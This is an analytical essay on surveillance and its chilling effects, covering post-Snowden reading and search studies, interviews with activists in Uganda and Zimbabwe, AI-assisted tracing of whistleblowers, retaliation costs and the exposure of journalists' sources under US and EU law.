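### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency began in June 2013 and let researchers study behaviour outside an experiment. They looked for changes in what people read and searched for afterwards.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined more than 81 million views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics such as al-Qaeda and jihad. Citizen Lab reports that views fell by nearly 30% after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, and by more for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive.

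The drop is less clear in the monthly figures. According to the Reuters numbers in Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016), views rose from 2.2 million to 3.0 million a month before June 2013 and fell back to 2.2 million within two months. That was a 27% fall from the peak, but it only returned views to their starting level. They later dropped below 2.0 million, then stayed under 2.5 million. Something other than Snowden had caused the rise, possibly the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which probably sent many people to articles about terrorism. That effect may have been wearing off anyway. The later dip below 2.0 million is harder to explain this way, so surveillance may well have reduced views, though probably by less than 30%.

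Google searches allow a better comparison. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, which shows how popular a term is relative to all searches. People rated in advance how sensitive each term was. According to Priceonomics, the list included words that a Department of Homeland Security agency used to monitor social media, and about 50 fairly neutral terms. If interest in everything had fallen that summer, searches for the neutral terms would have fallen too.

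Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by about 5%, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Some journalists reported that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, a 2014 post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called that a "wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

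Tucker had thought it quite possible that nothing would change. In Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, she lists reasons to expect no effect, such as that the revelations might not interest many people. The finding is a little more credible because she was not simply confirming what she expected.

But the results changed between versions of the paper. StatsChat described the early finding as limited to the United States. The later *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) reports that users across the eleven countries avoided terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. Priceonomics reports that people outside the US also searched less for personally embarrassing terms, while Americans did not. If fear of the US government were the only cause, Americans should have reacted at least as strongly as foreigners, though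 American law protects them from that government better than it protects foreigners.

A fall in Google searches does not show that people stopped searching, because some of the missing searches may have moved to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. Festic and colleagues cite a study by Rosso and colleagues (2020), which found that traffic to DuckDuckGo rose sharply from June 2013.

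The deterrence formula can account for these results even though few readers probably thought they were likely to be punished. Most people gain very little from looking up jihad out of curiosity. If the benefit is 0.5 and the imagined harm of landing on a watchlist is 100, a chance of just over 0.5% of landing on one is enough to deter them. It would take a higher chance to deter someone with a strong reason to look.

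### Interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They were opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists, and all had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They had much more to lose than the participants in Switzerland, who had little to fear from giving an opinion about online dating.

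Many kept speaking but changed how they did it. A Ugandan who appeared on television had toned down his criticism because the station's owners also feared the surveillance, and he now had to "talk in parables". A Zimbabwean with a large following estimated that about a third of his tweets came from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to post them themselves. Another Zimbabwean, who does artistic work, had turned down well-paying clients for fear of clashing with the authorities.

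Surveillance also made people avoid each other. Some stayed away from anyone they thought the government was watching, and others found that acquaintances were staying away from them. Activists suspected friends and colleagues of informing, so they planned only with people they already trusted, which limited how many people could join a protest.

It is hard to say how much of this came from surveillance. In Zimbabwe, the authorities have detained, tortured and abducted political opponents, and interviewees often mentioned these dangers. The surveillance combined digital monitoring with informers and people who followed the interviewees. Murray and colleagues did not try to separate these, since their interviewees had experienced them together. But they argue that fear of harm is not the only cause, because some people don't want the state to notice them.

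Murray and colleagues sought out interviewees who believed the government was watching them, so the interviews cannot show how common such fears are among Ugandans or Zimbabweans in general. The interviews also missed anyone who had given up politics altogether, so they may understate how far surveillance silences people. They are most useful for showing how committed critics adapt. These critics kept speaking, but more vaguely, through others or to smaller groups.

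Murray and colleagues expect similar but weaker reactions elsewhere. They cite British research on anti-fracking protests, in which landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after the police contacted them.

### When people keep talking

Festic and colleagues also list studies in which people did not fall silent. One concerns Germany's NetzDG, a law intended to reduce hate speech on social media. Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than seven million comments, posted before and after the law took effect, on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets. The share of comments deleted rose slightly in the first two months, but the number and tone of comments gave no further sign of self-censorship.

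This result counts against the claim that any new control on speech makes people hold back. It is weaker evidence about identification, because NetzDG put its main duties on the platforms and did not make commenters much easier to find. A law that barely changes either the chance of being identified or the severity of retaliation should have little effect. The result also fits Penney's prediction that general laws chill speech less than surveillance does. The mix of commenters could still have changed without showing in the totals, if cautious people left and others commented more.

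China's national security law carries severe penalties in Hong Kong, but Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024) surveyed 504 residents in two waves and found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government were more afraid of the law. Those who were more afraid took more steps to protect their privacy and were more politically engaged.

One explanation is that privacy settings lowered the chance of identification enough to make speaking worth the risk again. Similarly, a survey of 484 Turkish users of X, also on Festic's list, found that those who felt more watched were less willing to speak out, but that this link was weaker among people with good online privacy skills. Another possibility is that politically active people had more reason both to be afraid and to protect themselves, in which case fear did not cause the engagement. The most frightened people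 may also have refused to answer a survey about politics.

By contrast, according to Daymude and colleagues, a study of Twitter users found that those in Hong Kong deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after the security law passed. Both findings could be true. A person who locks their account and talks politics with friends looks silent to a researcher who collects public tweets, but engaged to one who asks about private activity. The difference between public and private speech matters for accountability because a reporter or regulator can't act on a complaint that only the complainer's friends have read.

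Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) tested whether teaching people about privacy makes them hold back. They taught some of 500 mostly female Austrian students facts about data collection, and others how to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed the students' behaviour, and those who learned the facts reported less of a chilling effect over time. In the Swiss experiment, by contrast, reading about data collection made people less comfortable, but only by 0.17 points. An experiment with 500 people in separate groups would probably miss an effect that small. Festic and colleagues could detect it because they had more than 14,000 responses and compared people with themselves. The Swiss articles also described concrete consequences, while general facts may have made data collection seem more ordinary. An employer that explains its monitoring software in a training session might therefore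 frighten staff less than one whose software has just led to a dismissal.

### From internet users to witnesses

Together, the studies are good evidence that news of surveillance makes ordinary people slightly more cautious for a short time, and weaker evidence that it reduces what they read and search for over months. Where the authorities punish critics severely, people change what they say and whom they trust, although many carry on. None of these studies shows that surveillance silences most people in a democracy.

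It is unclear whether an insider who discovers wrongdoing would react more or less strongly to being watched than the people in these studies. Someone who has found falsified safety tests has more reason to speak than someone curious about jihad, and so should tolerate a much higher risk. Participants in the Swiss experiment could decline a question without consequence, whereas an employee who keeps quiet may have to live with having let something dangerous go on. But the employee has a job to lose and is one of the few people who could have known, and the employer already holds their messages and log-in records.

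Professionals such as reporters, lawyers and inspectors are in a different position because asking awkward questions is their job and their colleagues expect it. If Penney is right that people under surveillance follow the norms around them, being watched might even make a reporter in a good newsroom more determined to publish. Professionals also have legal protections and support from their employers. But they cannot switch to a safer subject as easily as a Wikipedia reader can, and they depend on sources who lack those protections.

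The effect of a small chill on reporting also depends on how many people know about the wrongdoing. Ruth, the engineer in the invented case of the faulty brake valve, had about forty colleagues who could open the same files. If each of the forty independently has a 5% chance of reporting the altered results, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If surveillance halves each person's chance to 2.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 64%. With only three witnesses, it falls from 14% to 7%. In practice the forty are not independent, because they work for the same employer and hear about the same dismissals. After seeing Ruth clear her desk, most of them may decide to keep quiet at the same time.

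## Whistleblowers: finding the source inside an organisation

An employer can find a leaker more easily than someone can unmask a stranger on a forum, because it already has the names of all the staff who could be responsible, along with their messages and log-in records. Many organisations still assume they will never find the source of a leak, according to Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026), although workplaces now document far more of what people do. Those records were of limited use when a person had to read them all.

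### From a published story to a list of names

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI traces leaks with a special version of ChatGPT. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes the search in this order:

1. A news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, and the security team feeds its text to the special ChatGPT.
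2. The system can read internal documents, emails and messages on Slack, the company's chat program. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information.
3. It shows who had access to them, and these people become possible sources.

The headline of Palazzolo's original story, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, also mentions access logs. A log usually gives a shorter list of possible sources than permissions do, because it shows who opened a file rather than everyone who could have.

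It is not known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or how this version of ChatGPT differs from others. The Decoder points out that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers employees' questions using Slack messages and shared documents. If the tool is based on that agent, leak tracing took OpenAI very little work to add, and any company that gives its staff a similar assistant could do the same.

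The method depends on the published information matching something in the company's records. If a source describes from memory what a manager said in a corridor, the company may have no record of it.

Companies also have good reasons to watch for leaks. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that in October 2026, after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can see sensitive information. The same controls would hinder both a foreign spy and an employee who wants to warn the public.

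### Government searches for leakers

The closest documented government equivalent is in the United States, where Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, set up the Director's Initiatives Group in 2025. According to *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, a page on her office's website, the team's tasks included "exposing unauthorized disclosures of classified intelligence".

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the group had sought emails and chat logs from several intelligence agencies and planned to use AI tools on them. The Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025) published a congressional letter warning that the effort might target analysts whom the administration considered disloyal. According to Josh Marcus's summary of the Post's story in The Independent, the agencies included the CIA and the National Security Agency, and the effort had so far been unsuccessful. The Post's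 sources also warned that so many messages in one place would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies. The administration rejected the story, which relied entirely on unnamed sources. According to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, Gabbard's office later said that the group's officers would return to other agencies and continue its work there.

In an earlier case that needed no AI, Gabbard said in February 2025 that she had dismissed over 100 people at 15 intelligence agencies after the discovery that NSA staff had been chatting about sex and gender transition surgery on a classified system. Government Executive (2025) reported that a month later her office, citing recent leaks to the press, announced a probe of the top-secret version of Intelink, the network that hosts such exchanges. None of these accounts describes an AI system that identified a leaker, though an agency would probably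 classify such a success.

### Fifty innocent suspects

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and one of them has given a document to a newspaper. The company's leak-tracing tool flags the leaker 70% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented, but they would be fairly good for a tool that infers the source from messages and log-ins.

The tool will flag about 50 innocent people, which is 1% of 4,999. It has a 70% chance of also flagging the leaker, so the chance that any one flagged person is the leaker is 0.7 / 50.7, or about 1.4%.

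A company that dismissed one flagged person at random would pick the leaker about once in 72 attempts. Such a tool can still deter people from leaking.

The list makes an ordinary investigation practical. Interviewing 5,000 people for two hours each takes 10,000 hours, while interviewing 51 takes about 100. If interviews expose the leaker in half the cases where she is on the list, her chance of being caught is 35%. An employee who would speak only if that chance were below 10%, as in the deterrence formula, stays silent.

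Some punishments also need no proof. A manager can pass over all 51 for promotion, or move them off interesting projects, without telling anyone why. The leaker then has a 70% chance of being punished and a loyal colleague has a 1% chance, so keeping quiet is still much safer.

Employees also don't know the tool's error rates. They know that the company searched, and perhaps that somebody left soon afterwards.

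The result changes a great deal with the number of people who could have leaked the document.

| People who had access | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the leaker |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 12% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 95% |

Tighter access controls work against whistleblowers because fewer people see the evidence and each of them is easier to find. A company that shows its safety tests to five people hardly needs AI to trace a leak, but if it shares them with all its staff, most of the people AI flags will be innocent.

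Repeated leaks also make a source easier to identify. If the same employee leaks twice and the tool makes independent mistakes each time, it has a 49% chance of flagging her both times, and it will also flag an average of 0.5 innocent people both times. Someone flagged twice is therefore the leaker about half the time. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because an administrator who can open every file would look suspicious after every leak.

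### What retaliation costs, and whether it keeps people quiet

Leak tracing raises the chance that an employer finds the whistleblower. Most research on whistleblowing deals with what happens to her afterwards.

Higher unemployment benefits reduce the financial loss from losing a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in these benefits in the US, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not mainly unfounded. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation is more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. This is good evidence that fear of losing a job keeps real safety problems hidden.

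Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, measured the losses of up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, which let them claim a share of any money the government recovered. More than a third of them said in their lawsuits that the firm had fired them, and only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation.

To estimate the longer-term loss, they compared whistleblowers with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar positions at the same firm. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500. The researchers inferred income from the median in each person's neighbourhood. That method misses someone who earns less but stays in the same house, so the true loss may be larger. Rank-and-file employees bore most of it, while managers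 lost little, according to the researchers' summary, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*

The average whistleblower in the study could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years. Higher rewards also brought in more cases. After three appeals court decisions raised the potential payout in some districts, whistleblowers there filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated the average allegation there for 36.5% longer, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was more valuable.

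These results suggest that retaliation is survivable, but only for people who can claim a reward. A source who gives a newspaper evidence of a dangerous product usually gets no reward. Outside reward programmes, the losses can be severe. VoxDev, a website about development economics, cites 2023 research finding that people who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large falls in employment and earnings that lasted at least five years.

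### What employees believe about anonymity

Anonymity encourages people to report only if they trust it, and many do not. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a survey by Leonelli of almost 4,000 employees, 59% of whom believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. Leak tracing would only confirm what these employees already expect, so it has more power to silence the other 41%.

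Their study suggests that news can shift such decisions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, issues a press release about a violation only if the penalty exceeds a threshold. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where OSHA had issued a release with counties in the same state where the penalty was below the threshold. After a release, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. Inspections and recorded violations also rose, and injuries fell over the next two years.

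The effect disappeared after about six months and was concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers have more protection against retaliation. All 554 releases together led to only about 400 extra tips. Still, if workers respond to news that a regulator acted on a complaint, they may also respond to news that an employer traced a leak.

#### Immunity and anonymity in the laboratory

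In June 2016, researchers at the University of Hamburg tested two whistleblower protections, immunity and anonymity, on 147 students. One student played a manager who could embezzle money at the expense of a third player. Another played an employee who saw this and could report it. The manager then decided whether to cooperate by sending the employee money, which was tripled, or to take some of the employee's money. Under immunity, the manager could not take money from an employee who had reported. Under anonymity, the manager learned of the report only after making this decision.

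| Protection | Employees who would report real embezzlement | Employees who would report an honest manager | Managers who embezzled | Managers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 17% |

Immunity clearly increased honest reporting and reduced embezzlement. Anonymity alone seemed to do the same, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The test of anonymity was also weaker, because it compared separate groups of students, while the test of immunity compared the same students before and after.

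If immunity matters more than anonymity, a good law could make up for much of the anonymity that AI takes away. But immunity in the game was automatic and complete, and no court provides that. It also encouraged false reports. More than half of the employees with both protections were willing to report a manager who had done nothing wrong, since reporting guaranteed that they kept their money. The students played for about ten euros each, so their choices are weak evidence of how people behave when their careers are at stake.

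#### Deniability in Bangladeshi garment factories

Workers in field experiments in Bangladesh had more to fear. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone for a large clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was. Some workers heard in advance that the survey would automatically record one in five answers as "yes", whatever the worker said, so a manager who saw a "yes" could not tell whether the worker had complained.

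Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% from a rate of 1.8%, and reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers had been more willing to report, rose by 45% from 9.9%.

The researchers could still calculate the true rate, because they knew how many false answers they had added. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* estimates that 7.7% of workers have suffered sexual harassment. At that rate, about 26% of the records will show a "yes", and only three in ten of those workers will actually have been harassed. The false answers protect workers, just as false alarms protect a leaker among 5,000 employees.

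In another version of the survey, interviewers left out questions that could identify the worker, such as the supervisor's name, but this had no clear effect. Workers may have doubted that leaving out a few questions would hide them from an employer that already knew who they were. An answer that proved nothing was safer, even if the employer linked it to a name.

Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) also worked with an independent helpline for Bangladeshi garment workers. After they trained workers in 167 factories to use it, calls about non-urgent problems rose by 44%. Calls about urgent problems, including physical and sexual harassment, did not rise. These had been rare, at about one call per factory every six years (0.014 per factory per month). Telling people about a safe channel seems to bring out more reports of non-urgent problems but not of urgent ones, though with so few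 urgent calls the study could easily have missed a change.

The same experiment tests a reporting escrow, in which the helpline holds a complaint until enough other workers have made the same one, so nobody has to be the first to complain. The researchers had no results to report in March 2025. *Whistleblowing and Worker Wellbeing*, from the funder, G²LM|LIC, has since described the research as completed but given no findings.

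None of these studies measured the effect of AI monitoring. They examined changes in what retaliation costs, what a whistleblower can earn, or how easily a worker can deny having complained. A direct test would compare reports from similar workplaces before and after some of them introduced leak tracing. Without one, the size of the effect is a guess. The studies do support the view that leak tracing would reduce reporting, since people report more when they have less to fear.

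### What the law covers once an employer finds the source

Legal protection for whistleblowers whose names are known only partly reduces the need for anonymity, because it depends on whom they told and what they reported.

The European Union passed a general directive on whistleblowers in 2019. According to Dey and colleagues, it encourages people to report to their employer first and to go to a regulator only if the firm cannot resolve the issue. It does not require member states to pay rewards. An employee who reports internally first gives her name to the organisation she is accusing before any outsider knows about the problem. If the same matter later leaks, the employer has reason to suspect her even without surveillance software.

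The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Protection for private-sector workers mostly covers particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

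This leaves a gap for employees of AI companies, because many of the risks they worry about are not illegal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

California's SB 53 protects people who warn about AI risks only if the danger is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

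The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken, and would stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August 2026. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention", but did not include them in the minimum they expected from a federal AI law.

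#### Proving retaliation

Even a worker the law protects has to show that her employer punished her for speaking. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* gives the example of a worker who calls the agency about a fire hazard and tells her employer about the call. A few days later, the employer refuses her a shift swap that it allows everyone else. If it refused because of the call, it broke the law. Her case is fairly easy to make because she told the employer about the call herself.

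Secret leak tracing makes retaliation harder to prove. An employer that has identified a source from its records can wait three months, dismiss her in a round of redundancies and deny knowing what she did. The search may leave a record that would prove the employer knew, but she first has to know that the record exists.

Employers can also give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI's account is true.

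#### What a successful claim brings

Many complaints never reach a decision. *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, published in 2020 by NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, found that over six months of the pandemic OSHA had dismissed or closed 54% of complaints without investigation and resolved 2%. An OSHA investigation took 279 days on average that year, 86% longer than in 2010, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. These figures come from an unusually busy year, and other agencies may do better.

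Compensation for retaliation depends on the law that applies. A worker who suffers retaliation for union activity, for example, can recover only her lost wages, minus whatever she earned elsewhere in the meantime. EPI, a US think tank that studies labour, points out that the employer pays no fine. A large company can therefore silence a critic for relatively little money.

Other laws allow more. In October 2024 a federal judge ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two employees and pay them $453,000, according to OSHA. CSX had fired them after they raised safety concerns in 2017. The law worked, but their colleagues had seen them fired up to seven years before the ruling.

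## Journalists, observers and their sources

A whistleblower who goes to the press leaves traces in both her employer's records and the reporter's. The reporter's records put far more people at risk because they cover everyone the reporter talks to. In January 2026, FBI agents took the phone and laptops of Hannah Natanson, who reported on the US federal workforce for the Washington Post, to look for evidence about one of her confidential sources. By then she had drawn on more than 1,200 such sources in a year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

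Outsiders can identify a reporter's contacts from phone and internet company records, from location data that advertisers collect, by using spyware, or by legally forcing the reporter to hand over equipment or testify.

### Phone and message records

A phone company's log shows which numbers a reporter called and when, but not what anyone said. US prosecutors can demand the log from the company, and a judge can forbid the company to tell the reporter. Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist, co-wrote a New York Times story in September 2025 about a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea. His lawyers learned in November 2026 that the Justice Department had sought his phone records from AT&T, probably a year earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. The Tracker could not tell from court filings whether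 AT&T had complied, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which runs the Tracker, states in *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources* that the department obtained the records.

Prosecutors also sought data from LinkedIn on Cole and four other Times reporters. According to Yemi, in *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ's secret records grab*, they wanted an 18-month log of whom the reporters had exchanged private messages with. Such a log can reveal more than a phone log because LinkedIn members usually give their real name and employer, so nobody has to work out who owns a number.

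LinkedIn challenged the order. On 10 November 2026, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states unanimously found the demand "substantially overbroad" because it would expose sources who had nothing to do with the leak (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*, 2026). The judges told the lower court to narrow the order, so prosecutors may still get part of the log.

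AI adds little to the basic search for a reporter's source. If 40 officials knew a secret and the reporter's log lists 500 people, any spreadsheet can find the names on both lists, often only one or two. AI is more useful for investigating the rest of the log. An agency that once had no time to look into those people could now have software check where each of them works and what they might have been discussing.

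### Location data sold through advertising

Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, used a free sample from a US data broker to find out where one of his colleagues had been. The sample contained about 100 million locations from a million devices over two weeks in 2025. The Committee to Protect Journalists describes the case in its August 2026 special report, *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*.

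Much of this data comes from code that advertising companies supply to app developers and that can collect a phone's location. More comes from the auctions that decide which ad a person sees. Each time an app or website has an ad space to fill, it sends a profile of the user to many potential bidders, who can keep the data even if they lose. The profile usually carries an advertising ID, a number assigned to the device, instead of a name. But very few people could own a phone that is at one address at night and in a newsroom during the day, and the US Federal Trade Commission has said that these IDs "provide no anonymity". Ingo Dachwitz, who covers data brokers for the German site netzpolitik.org and had allowed a weather app to track his location, found some of his own data in a similar free sample.

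Location data can put a source at risk by showing their phone beside a reporter's. The journalist Jack Poulson told CPJ about a source who worked for a company with this kind of data. After the two met in person, the source realised that the company could probably tell, panicked, and refused to speak to him again.

The free sample would probably have missed any single meeting. It held about seven locations per device per day. If those were spread evenly and both phones were in the sample, the chance that both recorded a location during a particular one-hour meeting would be about 7%. Over ten such meetings, the chance of at least one match would be about 50%. Paying customers may get denser data, but Joseph Cox, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning up.

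Governments can buy the data in a more convenient form. Citizen Lab found that customers of Webloc, a tracking system from the US company Penlink, have included Hungarian intelligence, police in El Salvador, and US military and law enforcement agencies. Penlink disputed the findings and told CPJ that it vets foreign customers and forbids them from using its products to abuse human rights.

Agencies can also avoid needing a warrant by buying data. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling concerned police requests for phone location data. CPJ points to a proposed law, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, that would stop agencies from buying anything they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, speaking in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), called the use of surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

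Finding two phones in the same place is ordinary database work, but AI can help identify which of the hundreds of people near a reporter each week might be a source by combining their movements with their jobs and online posts. CPJ describes no confirmed case of a source being exposed through advertising data, though one person told CPJ that they had refused a request to track a US-based journalist this way. Such an exposure would be hard to confirm because the tracking leaves no trace on the phone.

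### Spyware

Encrypted apps such as Signal protect messages on their way between phones, but spyware reads them on the phone itself. An April 2026 study by the International Federation of Journalists describes a commercial industry that sells spyware such as Pegasus, Predator and Graphite to both democracies and authoritarian governments, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *New research paints a bleak picture of industrial-scale surveillance threats*.

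Phone makers have made their phones more secure, and so more expensive to break into. Some spyware companies have responded by developing a way to infect phones through online advertisements. Omer Benjakob, who broke that story for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, told CPJ that nobody had yet publicly reported a confirmed infection of this kind.

AI can sort through what spyware collects, such as years of messages, but breaking into each phone is expensive, so spyware is better suited to targeting a few reporters than a whole press corps.

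### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

The FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor with a top-secret clearance, on 8 January 2026, six days before it searched Natanson's home. On five occasions, he had accessed classified information that then appeared in Post articles she wrote or co-wrote. The emptywheel blog post *In Indictment of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, DOJ Proves It Didn't Need to Search* (2026) argues that prosecutors needed nothing from her, because they already had screenshots of him allegedly sending her photographs of classified documents.

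Magistrate Judge William Porter had rejected the first two versions of the warrant, partly because the government seemed to be trying to learn about Natanson's other sources. He then approved a search for records since October 2025 relating to Perez-Lugones. The agents nevertheless took entire devices, including two laptops, a phone, a hard drive and a voice recorder. Natanson told the court that the devices held more than 30,000 emails and gave access to the Post's unfinished stories, according to The Dissenter's *Reporter Raided By FBI Lost Contact With Over 1,000 Sources*.

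The court found probable cause for the search partly because she and Perez-Lugones had taken the precaution of using Signal and setting their messages to delete themselves after a day.

The government proposed that its own separate "filter team" go through everything and pass on only what the warrant covered. With a language model, that team could quickly list everyone in the 30,000 emails who seemed to work for the government. The court's opinion does not mention AI, but once software can do the sorting, a government that holds the devices no longer has to choose which sources to spend time on.

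In February Porter ruled that the court would review the devices itself. He wrote that letting the government do it would be "leaving the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that decision on 4 May. Porter had not yet begun the review.

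### The attempt to make Matthew Cole name his sources

In February 2026 the Justice Department summoned Cole to testify before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, and to hand over two years of notes. The demand covers about two dozen confidential sources, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026). A magistrate judge recommended in July that the court enforce the subpoena. A district judge was due to hear Cole's objections on 19 November. The Reporters Committee's page on the case, updated the next day, lists no decision. If Cole loses and still refuses to comply, he could face heavy fines or jail.

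Three other Times reporters faced a similar demand over their stories about the jet that Qatar gave President Trump. The government withdrew those subpoenas in July 2026 after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

Technology can weaken the protection a source gets from a reporter's refusal to testify. A reporter who goes to jail rather than name a source achieves little if prosecutors can identify the source from phone records and access logs.

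### What press law covers

Natanson and Cole have so far had different results under the same appeals court's rules. Under those rules, judges decide whether prosecutors can override a reporter's right to protect sources by weighing whether the information is relevant, whether prosecutors could get it another way, and whether they have a compelling interest in it. In 2013 the appeals court ruled that a reporter could not refuse to testify about facts at the heart of a leak prosecution. Natanson's case was about material unrelated to the investigation, and much of the LinkedIn log was also unrelated. The courts have therefore better protected sources the government comes across by accident than the source it is looking for.

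Natanson could also rely on the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which bars most searches for journalists' material and encourages prosecutors to use subpoenas instead. A reporter can contest a subpoena before handing anything over, whereas a search comes without warning. The government did not mention the act when it applied for the warrant. Porter wrote that this omission had seriously undermined his confidence in what the government told the court.

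Most US states have shield laws that let reporters refuse, to varying degrees, to name their sources. These laws do not bind federal prosecutors, who brought all the cases above. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed a Justice Department policy that had largely protected journalists in leak investigations, though she said prosecutors would seek reporters' records only as a last resort.

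The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation most of which has applied since August 2025, forbids member states to make journalists reveal their sources, or to search them, monitor them or put spyware on their devices to identify their sources. Exceptions need a basis in law, an overriding public interest and approval from a judge or another independent authority, normally in advance. Spyware is allowed only in investigations of serious crimes.

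It is less clear how these protections apply to data that a government buys. CPJ cites a June 2026 study of European and American law that found "significant legal gaps and ambiguities" in the rules on commercially sourced data. Laws that restrict only governments would also not cover a private investigator working for a company.

### Whether sources stop talking

Reporters have said for more than a decade that surveillance makes their work harder. For *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists, many of whom said sources had become more reluctant to talk. A minority of American writers told PEN America in 2013 that they had avoided certain topics.

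The Pew Research Center's 2015 survey of 671 investigative journalists found that concerns about surveillance had affected how they worked more than what they covered. About half had changed the way they stored or shared sensitive documents. In the previous year, 14% said, these concerns had kept them from pursuing a story or contacting a source, or had made them think of leaving investigative journalism.

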